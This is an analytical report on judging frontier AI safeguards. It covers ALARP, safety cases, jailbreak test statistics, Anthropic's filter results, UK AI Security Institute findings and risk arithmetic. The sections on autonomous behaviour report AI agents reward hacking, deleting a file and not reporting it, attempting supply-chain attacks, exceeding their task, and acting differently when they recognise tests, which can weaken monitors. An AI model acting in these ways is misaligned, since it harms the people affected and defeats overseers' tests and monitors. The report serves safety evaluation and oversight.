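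Suppose a further protection has a net cost of *C* and would prevent harm valued at *B*. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it whenever *C* > *B*. Under the British rule, the operator may reject it only if *C* > *gB*, where *g* is well above 1. A protection that costs £3 million and prevents £1 million of harm fails the ordinary test, but the operator would still have to adopt it if *g* were 10. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE says that the disproportion must always be gross, but its guidelines do not define "gross". SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* adds that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and is older than Britain's main health and safety statute.

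Applied to a frontier model, this rule would be stricter than Anthropic's 2025 reading of its own policy. Anthropic declined measures whose costs would be disproportionate to their benefits, whereas a mine owner had to show that the costs were grossly disproportionate. The developer would also have to justify leaving out each mitigation it did not adopt. It could not use the cost of those mitigations, however high, to excuse a risk too great for any benefit to justify.

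That upper region exists only if someone decides where it starts, and none of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had done so. To calculate *B*, a developer would also need to estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, and Anthropic said it could not make that kind of estimate with confidence.

Extreme harms cause a further problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, so the acceptable probability in an expected-cost calculation would be zero. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, because the operator may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. I do not think ALARP is enough by itself. No finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so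 the operator could never stop adding protections unless somebody first put a finite value on the harm.

### How a safety case works

In several British industries, an operator meets its burden of proof by writing a safety case. The nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries adopted them after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics complained that design rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. According to Buhl and colleagues, whoever writes a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and has to argue convincingly against that assumption.

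Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards has all the main parts:

- The claim is that the safeguards make the model robust to persistent attempts to misuse it for weapons.
- The argument is that an attacker would need help over weeks, would therefore need a highly effective universal jailbreak, and would rarely find one that lasted.
- The evidence includes the public challenge and a test of repairs. After Anthropic retrained its filters on variations of earlier attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.
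- A rebuttal is a reason to doubt the claim, the argument or the evidence. One is that the challenge tested filters for chemical weapons, while the filters Anthropic deployed were smaller and at first covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic acknowledged that the differences between the filters weakened its evidence. It responded in part by testing them on attacks that had previously worked. The newer filters blocked 98.3% of these attacks, and an older, heavily tested version blocked 93.1%. This result gives some reassurance about known attacks, but much less about new ones.

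Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments a developer can make into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the safety measures in place. A trustworthiness argument is that it would behave well even though it could cause a catastrophe, and a deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the types in this order as systems become more powerful. Anthropic made the first such move with Opus 4, when it could no longer rule out dangerous capability and had to argue from its controls. None of the sixteen example arguments in the paper got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

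Even an inability argument has several steps, and each can fail. Testers think of ways users or the model could cause a catastrophe, design tasks that anyone attempting it in those ways would have to be able to do, and train the model specifically to do those tasks. If the model still fails, they infer that it could not cause the catastrophe. This inference holds only if the testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause one, an assumption Clymer and colleagues consider hard to justify.

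*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a weaker kind of argument, which it calls guideline-based. The developer claims that its system complies with a safety framework and that no compliant system poses an unacceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues would not accept the first claim alone, because a safety case must also justify the framework. The second claim is likely to be harder to defend, since most frontier safety frameworks don't define "acceptable".

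A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that several leading developers referred to safety cases in their frameworks, but adoption was limited and experts disagreed about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 10% on one relevant criterion. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, but did not set out how the company would collect the evidence.

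Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Most AI safety cases cover only deployment, and rely on the fact that testers have not found a serious problem in the finished system. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but their case for safety also depends on decisions they made throughout the design. A safety case begun after training comes too late to inform the decision whether to keep training a model. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to training decisions, but they concentrate on deployment.

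### The danger of arguing towards a conclusion

In the best-known failure of a safety case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry (the Nimrod Review of 2009), recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who consulted none of the people who flew or maintained it at its home base. Officials signed the case off while about 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or without proper mitigation.

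*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the finding of Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review that the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case were supposed to prove the aircraft safe, but they began by believing it was, so the burden of proof moved to anyone who disagreed. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and complained that safety cases were often self-fulfilling prophecies, whose writers argued that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

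The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a broader criticism of safety cases, which she defines as arguments for why a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence for what one already thinks. Someone writing such an argument has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once there is enough. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

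Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias is real. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that this is why Britain and Australia rely on regulators to challenge offshore oil and gas companies' safety cases rigorously. He worked for the British regulator and helped to develop its offshore regime, so he is not neutral, but he fairly objects that Leveson gave no source for her claim that some industries using safety cases had much higher accident rates, and that the Nimrod case was an unusually bad example of the method. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards.

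In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are less confident, although they work on safety cases themselves. They call the evidence for the method's value poor, since it consists largely of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects. They add that most safety methods have the same problem, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Detailed technical standards are one alternative, but a company can follow them without thinking about hazards the standards don't cover. That weakness seems particularly serious for frontier AI, where systems change quickly and few detailed standards exist.

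Several proposals would make it harder for safety case authors to ignore contrary evidence. Haddon-Cave considers safety cases invaluable but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to discourage authors from assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues would have evaluators review a separate risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases. This is a reasonable complaint about how Clymer and colleagues use the term, but it does not show that an opposing case would be useless. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a more modest change, in which authors would record each rebuttal, its possible impact and their reasons for dismissing it, so that a reviewer could check those reasons.

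AI-written documents could make the problem worse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a developer under time pressure could produce a coherent safety case that nobody there really understands. They propose requiring the decision-maker to explain the case, make predictions from it, challenge it, revise it, and list whatever they do not understand. They applied the idea to a fictional robotics company and designed tests of understanding, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

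Wilkinson's remedy depends on a regulator that can reject a weak safety case, but frontier developers often judge their own. Outsiders do sometimes review these cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers checked the logic, weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims, but unlike a regulator, they had no power to hold the model back if the case failed.

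## Test the safeguards and read the results

A safety case for a frontier model usually depends on tests of the model's safeguards. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails, how much effort it takes to make it fail, how much an attacker gains from a failure, and how quickly the developer can repair it. A safeguard may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so developers and overseers can rarely tell from a single figure whether it is good enough.

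### What the tests measure

The simplest figure is the share of attempts that succeed. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives this figure for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt has a 6.2% chance of breaking the biological safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 2.9% chance against those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

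Attackers can try more than once, so testers also measure how much time or money it takes to break the safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

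Two jailbreaks that take the same effort can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. In 2026 Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with outside partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November, modelled on the one that security researchers use for software flaws. SecurityBrief UK describes a version with four scores, which raters add together:

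- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond public tools and sources;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill or effort it takes to turn into a practical attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using a set of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter therefore doesn't always get the model's full ability, though the difference between the two results suggests a better jailbreak could preserve more of it.

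The speed of repair matters because a jailbreak is useful only while it works. If a new public jailbreak appears on average *U* days after the developer fixes the last one, and each fix takes *T* days, a working jailbreak is available for *T*/(*U* + *T*) of the time. With *U* at 45 days and *T* at 5, that is 10%. If each fix takes 30 days instead, it is 40%, even though the filters are no easier to break. Anthropic's 2025 estimate of how often a public jailbreak would be available therefore depended on fast repairs as well as strong filters.

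### How much a clean run proves

Testers sometimes find no failures. If each trial independently has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. Testers would need 30,000 such trials to lower that upper bound to one in 10,000. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

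The formula works reasonably well for a machine part under steady use but badly for a jailbreak, because attackers learn from each attempt, concentrate on whatever seems promising, and share what they find. An attacker's chance of success may be close to zero until they discover a weak point and close to 100% afterwards, so the formula has no fixed *p* to bound.

The messages in Gray Swan's November contest do not look like independent trials. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message had had an independent 2.8% chance, almost anyone who sent the average number would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did, about a quarter of the participants, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but the pattern also fits participants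 repeatedly reusing methods that had worked.

Anthropic's filters provide a more direct example. Paid red-teamers sent 569,000 queries to one version, and none of their jailbreaks got answers to all the test questions with detail similar to an unprotected model's. Taken at face value, the formula would put the chance of a universal jailbreak below about 1 in 190,000 per query. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

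The bound holds only for the kind of attempt the testers made. If testers with the skill, time and money of a likely attacker fail to break the safeguards, that is fairly good evidence that such an attacker would fail too, but weak evidence about a more capable one.

### Anthropic's tests of its filters

Anthropic has published detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, the family of filters it deployed with Claude Opus 4. Its researchers write a list of the content they want to allow and forbid, use a language model to generate many examples of each, and train the filters on those examples. In the first design, separate filters check the request and the answer, and the system can cut off an answer partway through.

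In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

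That is a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which few customers would have tolerated. The researchers then built a more practical version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters.

One report from the prototype test at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The filter had flagged the harmful text, but a software error let the system keep sending the answer for a short time afterwards. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this error.

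Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge, which it later cited as evidence for the safeguards on Opus 4, ran for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports about 3,700 hours of effort and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got answers to all the questions in the first five days. All four successes came in the last two days, including one with a universal jailbreak and one with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have reported no successes.

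The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could fix them. On the other hand, a determined group or a government could spend far more than the $10,000 and $20,000 offered as prizes.

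In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the filters. They counted a high-risk breach whenever a jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Queries | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million queries | Added computing cost, relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
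| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two stages, with a cheaper filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

Four of the breaches in the previous generation were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. The paid testers found one more in the second version after 100 hours, and none in the other two versions.

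The production version first checks signals inside the protected model, which takes almost no extra compute, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a full filter. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it and found only one high-risk breach, after 30 hours. In a month-long background trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

The large fall in cost is credible, and it matters for the verdict because a developer can hardly call a safeguard disproportionate when it adds so little cost. The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk breaches on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

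### What the UK AI Security Institute found

A developer that tests its own filters chooses the testers, the questions and the stopping point. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, offers an outside check. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

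The effort needed to defeat safeguards had grown considerably, however. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, with the help of a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

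Progress has been uneven. In a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More recently, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

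Greater ability does not seem to make a model much harder to attack. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them.

This finding makes it harder to conclude from a failed test that no mitigation would be good enough. If testers break one company's safeguards in 10 minutes but need seven hours to break a rival's for the same kind of request, the first company probably had better safeguards available. Concluding that no mitigation would be good enough is more reasonable for a model with published weights, because its developer has fewer safeguards to fall back on.

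Seven hours is still less than a specialist's working day, and it would be a small part of the work for someone planning to spend months on a weapon. If a specialist publishes a jailbreak, a novice can use it without spending those hours. The growing effort needed to find a jailbreak is useful mainly because, if somebody is watching, it gives developers and police more time to notice an attacker.

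### Tests of what a model does by itself

Jailbreak tests cover misuse by people, but developers also need to know whether a model will cheat, exceed its authority or cause damage when nobody has asked it to. To find out, testers give it a task in a simulated workplace or computer network and record what it does. They may switch off its filters to see what it would otherwise attempt. The UK AI Security Institute did this for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), in which the model attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

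Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, and that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

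GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also varied widely among models from the same developer. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good result for one model will carry over to its next.

The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and the 1.1% of its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol could easily be noise, partly because five repeats of one scenario are not five independent trials. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise. Even so, a model that behaves well in all 25 scenarios may behave badly in another.

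A low rate is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute notes that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and some can deliberately underperform when testers tell them to. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no instance of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, however, models noticed the test and acted differently.

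The search could cover only what the models wrote or did. Such a search depends on monitorability, which is how reliably overseers can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. The institute expects that more capable models may complete complicated tasks with fewer written steps, which would make deliberate underperformance harder to detect. It also found that its detection methods became less accurate when a larger model worked on a more complex task, partly because monitors struggle to tell deliberate failure from honest mistakes.

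Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *q* when it thinks a situation is real, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, and the monitor catches a share *d* of the misbehaviour, the testers will measure a rate of *q*(1 − *a*)*d*. Say they measure 1% with a monitor that catches 80% of cases. If the model recognises half the tests, its true rate is 2.5%, and if it recognises nine in ten, its true rate is 12.5%. The measured rate could therefore fall from one model to the next without any improvement in behaviour, because the newer model is better at spotting tests or because its reasoning has become harder to read.

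Testers rarely know *a* or *d* precisely. In later work on cheating, the UK AI Security Institute estimated how often its monitor missed known examples. Because the monitor misses some cheating, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. Monitoring inside a company has similar limits. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

Test awareness is less of a problem for filters, which generally treat a request the same way whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. A developer can therefore trust a clean test of its filters more than an equally clean test of its model's behavior, provided the testers were as skilled as the attackers the developer is worried about.

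### Which result would count as a failure

The definition of failure can determine the result before testing starts. Every system the UK institute reported on would fail if any universal jailbreak counted as a failure, but several would probably pass if only jailbreaks that a novice could find in an afternoon counted.

Anthropic's results show that whether safeguards pass a test depends on how failure is defined. The 2026 production filters pass if failure means a universal jailbreak, but fail if it means a high-risk breach. In the 2025 prototype test, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions when answers needed half the detail of an unprotected model's, but none answered more than five when they needed full detail. Sharma and colleagues also thought that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicated.

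Developers' frameworks mostly do not define what counts as a failing test result for safeguards. In its comparison of 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's standard for deployment safeguards described high-level outcomes but no measurable protocols. OpenAI's framework called for a report on the safeguards' measured effectiveness but did not specify which result would make them insufficient. Meta's refusal scores are closer to a pass mark, although Meta does not treat them as decisive.

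A more useful test would be one the developer sets in advance. For example, it could decide that the safeguards fail if specialists find a universal jailbreak in less than 100 hours, or if repairs take longer than a week. If specialists then found such a jailbreak in seven hours, the safeguards would clearly fail. The developer would still have to justify the 100 hours, and could do so only by estimating how much harm attackers would cause at that level of effort. But if it changed the threshold after seeing the result, somebody would notice.

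### What has happened after a breach

In most of the published cases, the developer repaired the safeguards. After the February 2025 challenge, Anthropic said it would use the successful jailbreaks to improve its filters, and three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with newer filters. When further testing found 13 high-risk breaches in the previous generation of filters, its researchers designed better ones. The UK institute likewise describes its work with developers as finding weaknesses and helping to fix them. But its report concentrates on publicly released models, so it would not include a model that a company quietly withheld after a bad result.

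Gleave and colleagues write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which has a stake in how developers treat outside testers but has better contacts with developers than most testers do. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

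Halts have tended to start differently. OpenAI's August 2026 pause followed a security incident and early evidence of dangerous cyber ability. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public in early 2026 because of concerns about it. Claude Fable 5 is harder to classify. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had redeployed the model worldwide, it also published details of its cyber filters and the draft severity scale. The model had evidently been unavailable to at least some users, but the redeployment does not by itself show that a jailbreak was the reason.

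Overseers have halted work too. The UK AI Security Institute paused its own highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

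None of these cases clearly shows a jailbreak alone stopping a release. In several, the developer patched the breach and then released the system. These cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody publishes how many safeguard tests developers run or how many releases they delay as a result. An innocent explanation for the pattern is that a jailbreak usually gives engineers something specific to fix, whereas a sandbox escape or a jump in cyber ability may not. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer a patch, and a tester who sees only the repaired system cannot easily tell which reason was decisive.

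## Estimate the risk that remains

Whether filters that miss 10% of harmful requests are good enough depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how much the model would help them, and how much extra harm the developer will accept.

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, 20 people or groups make a serious attempt at some form of mass harm. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding without the model and a 6% chance with it if there are no safeguards. The uplift, or the extra chance of causing harm that comes from using the model, is therefore 5 percentage points, and the unprotected model adds an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 success a year. If the developer will tolerate only 0.01 a year, or one extra success a century, its safeguards can let through at most 1% of that uplift.

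The developer has two filters that each miss 10% of the help. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% gets past both, which just meets the limit. But suppose a shared weakness defeats both filters 5% of the time, and they fail independently otherwise. Then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, gets through, which is about six times the limit.

| Safeguards | Help that gets through | Added successes a year | Compared with the limit of 0.01 |
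|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 100 times too high |
| One filter | 10% | 0.1 | 10 times too high |
| Two filters that fail independently | 1% | 0.01 | Just meets it |
| Two filters with a shared weakness | About 6% | About 0.06 | 6 times too high |

The verdict is just as sensitive to the other inputs. With five attempts a year instead of 20, the safeguards could let through up to 4% of the help and still be good enough, but with 80 attempts the limit would be 0.25%.

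### When safeguards fail together

Testing the two filters separately would not show how many attempts get past both. Even if each filter missed exactly 10% of attempts, the share getting past both could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The developer needs to know how often the second filter misses attempts that got past the first. That rate must be 10% or less to meet the limit, but in the shared-weakness case it is about 41%.

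Developers can avoid the problem by attacking the filters as a single system, as Anthropic's red-teamers do. The problem remains for safeguards that are hard to test at the same time as the filters, such as account bans and staff investigations. Developers rarely publish how often these safeguards fail in the same cases as the filters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) notes that many of the jailbreaks its testers found exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may also stop undiscovered jailbreaks. Overlap between safeguards, by contrast, makes each breach worse.

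Some shared failures don't involve jailbreaks. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing how well the filters work could not have revealed that they were off. In the worked example, if 1% of the help got through a gap like that, the total getting through would rise from 1% to about 2%.

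An extra layer can make protection worse. Two filters in a row block a request if either one flags it, but some monitoring systems raise an alarm only if both stages flag a problem. If each stage independently catches 90% of problems, the two filters miss 1% and the two-stage monitor misses 19%. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's August 2026 report, describes this effect in Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had found.

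### A safety case with numbers in it

In the worked example, safeguards block a fixed share of the model's help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead treats safeguards as adding to the time an attacker needs. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that a public AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm a year. The developer is concerned with novice attackers who have less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if someone works on it for more than two weeks.

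The inputs come from three sources:

- Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long attackers persist, and their chance of success without the assistant.
- Tests of the unprotected model help the experts to estimate the chance of success with it, and how many requests a novice would make per day (*Q*).
- A red team measures *E(r)*, the total time it takes to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards.

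If *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p(t)* *f(t)* d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift in expected harm. The safeguards enter through one equation:

*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

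A novice who makes *r* requests reaches the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but takes *E(r)* longer. At five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If getting them past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days, and the risk falls to the extent that people give up before then. In the worked example, the safeguards would have to lower the average chance of success from 6% to 1.05%. The chance with no model is 1%, and a difference of 0.05 percentage points is too small to measure directly.

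To find *E(r)*, red-teamers work through a set of requests that experts consider representative, and the developer scores each answer against what the unprotected model would give. The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty, which is a separate team's estimate of how long it would take to get a new account past identity checks. This partly accounts for shared failures, because a jailbreak that hides a request from the filters also avoids the penalty for a ban.

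The hypothetical developer does not release the assistant if the estimate exceeds its limit. After release, the red team keeps working, and the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access if the estimate is on course to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is quick enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers needed time to use the assistant's help. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and leave open how a developer could make such a case for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

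The paper shows how a developer could get from a red-team result to a decision, but it does not show that any real assistant is safe. It uses what Clymer and colleagues call "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious.

The estimate assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It therefore keeps the number of attempts fixed, even if news of a helpful model tempts more people to try. In the worked example, suppose ten more people try each year because they hope the model will help. Even if the safeguards block all of its help, 30 attempts with a 1% chance each produce 0.3 successes a year instead of 0.2, and that increase is ten times the limit.

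The model also assumes that novices ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. A novice who worked out which few answers mattered most and sought only those would face much less delay than the model predicts.

The finished safety case lists "Expert assessment" as the evidence that the requests are representative, the assumptions cautious and the estimates conservative. The equations show which judgments the experts have to make, and others can use them to see how the verdict would change if those judgments were different. Estimates can also be too conservative, which Clymer and colleagues warn risks "crying wolf".

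### Whether rivals' models should lower the bar

Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk in a world without this particular assistant. Rivals' models still exist in that world, so the result is the marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models and tools already pose.

Suppose that in the worked example a rival already offers an unprotected model that raises the chance of success to 6%. A second, equally helpful model adds no further risk, so its developer could conclude that it needs no safeguards. The rival could say the same about its own model. Both calculations are correct, but together the two companies add one success a year.

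Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, nevertheless recommend using marginal risk to judge models that companies use internally. Under their test, a developer need only show that the risk is not meaningfully greater than the risk from publicly available AI systems and other tools. The test is hard to pass for the most capable model in the world, because no public model matches it, but easy for a company a year behind.

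The baseline can also rise over time, because once a company releases a model, that model becomes part of the public baseline for its next internal one. Ten successive models that each added 0.01 successes a year would all meet the limit in the worked example, but together they would add 0.1. Delaney and colleagues recommend quarterly reports partly to catch small changes that add up. Some frameworks prevent this problem by using a fixed baseline.

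The argument for counting rivals' models is that withholding one model does little good if attackers can use another. In its current policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy defines marginal risk analysis more narrowly than Delaney and colleagues do, as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" excludes many risks, because a rival that runs its model as a service could quickly repair the safeguards, whereas nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

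Anthropic reports figures, or at least ratings, for both the marginal risk and the absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If the absolute risk is high and the argument from marginal risk is a major factor in deciding to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also compare its protections with competitors' and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

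Reporting both is better than choosing one. Rivals' models are a good reason to doubt that one company could prevent much harm by halting, but they are not evidence that the company's safeguards work.

### How developers state the risk

Anthropic mostly states its conclusions in words. In a 2025 pilot report that concentrated on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk from misaligned actions by the model itself. The February 2026 report covered the company's models as a whole and four kinds of catastrophe:

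- sabotage by a model with access to important systems: "very low but not negligible";
- automated research that speeds up technology dangerously: "very low";
- known chemical or biological weapons: "very low but not negligible";
- new chemical or biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

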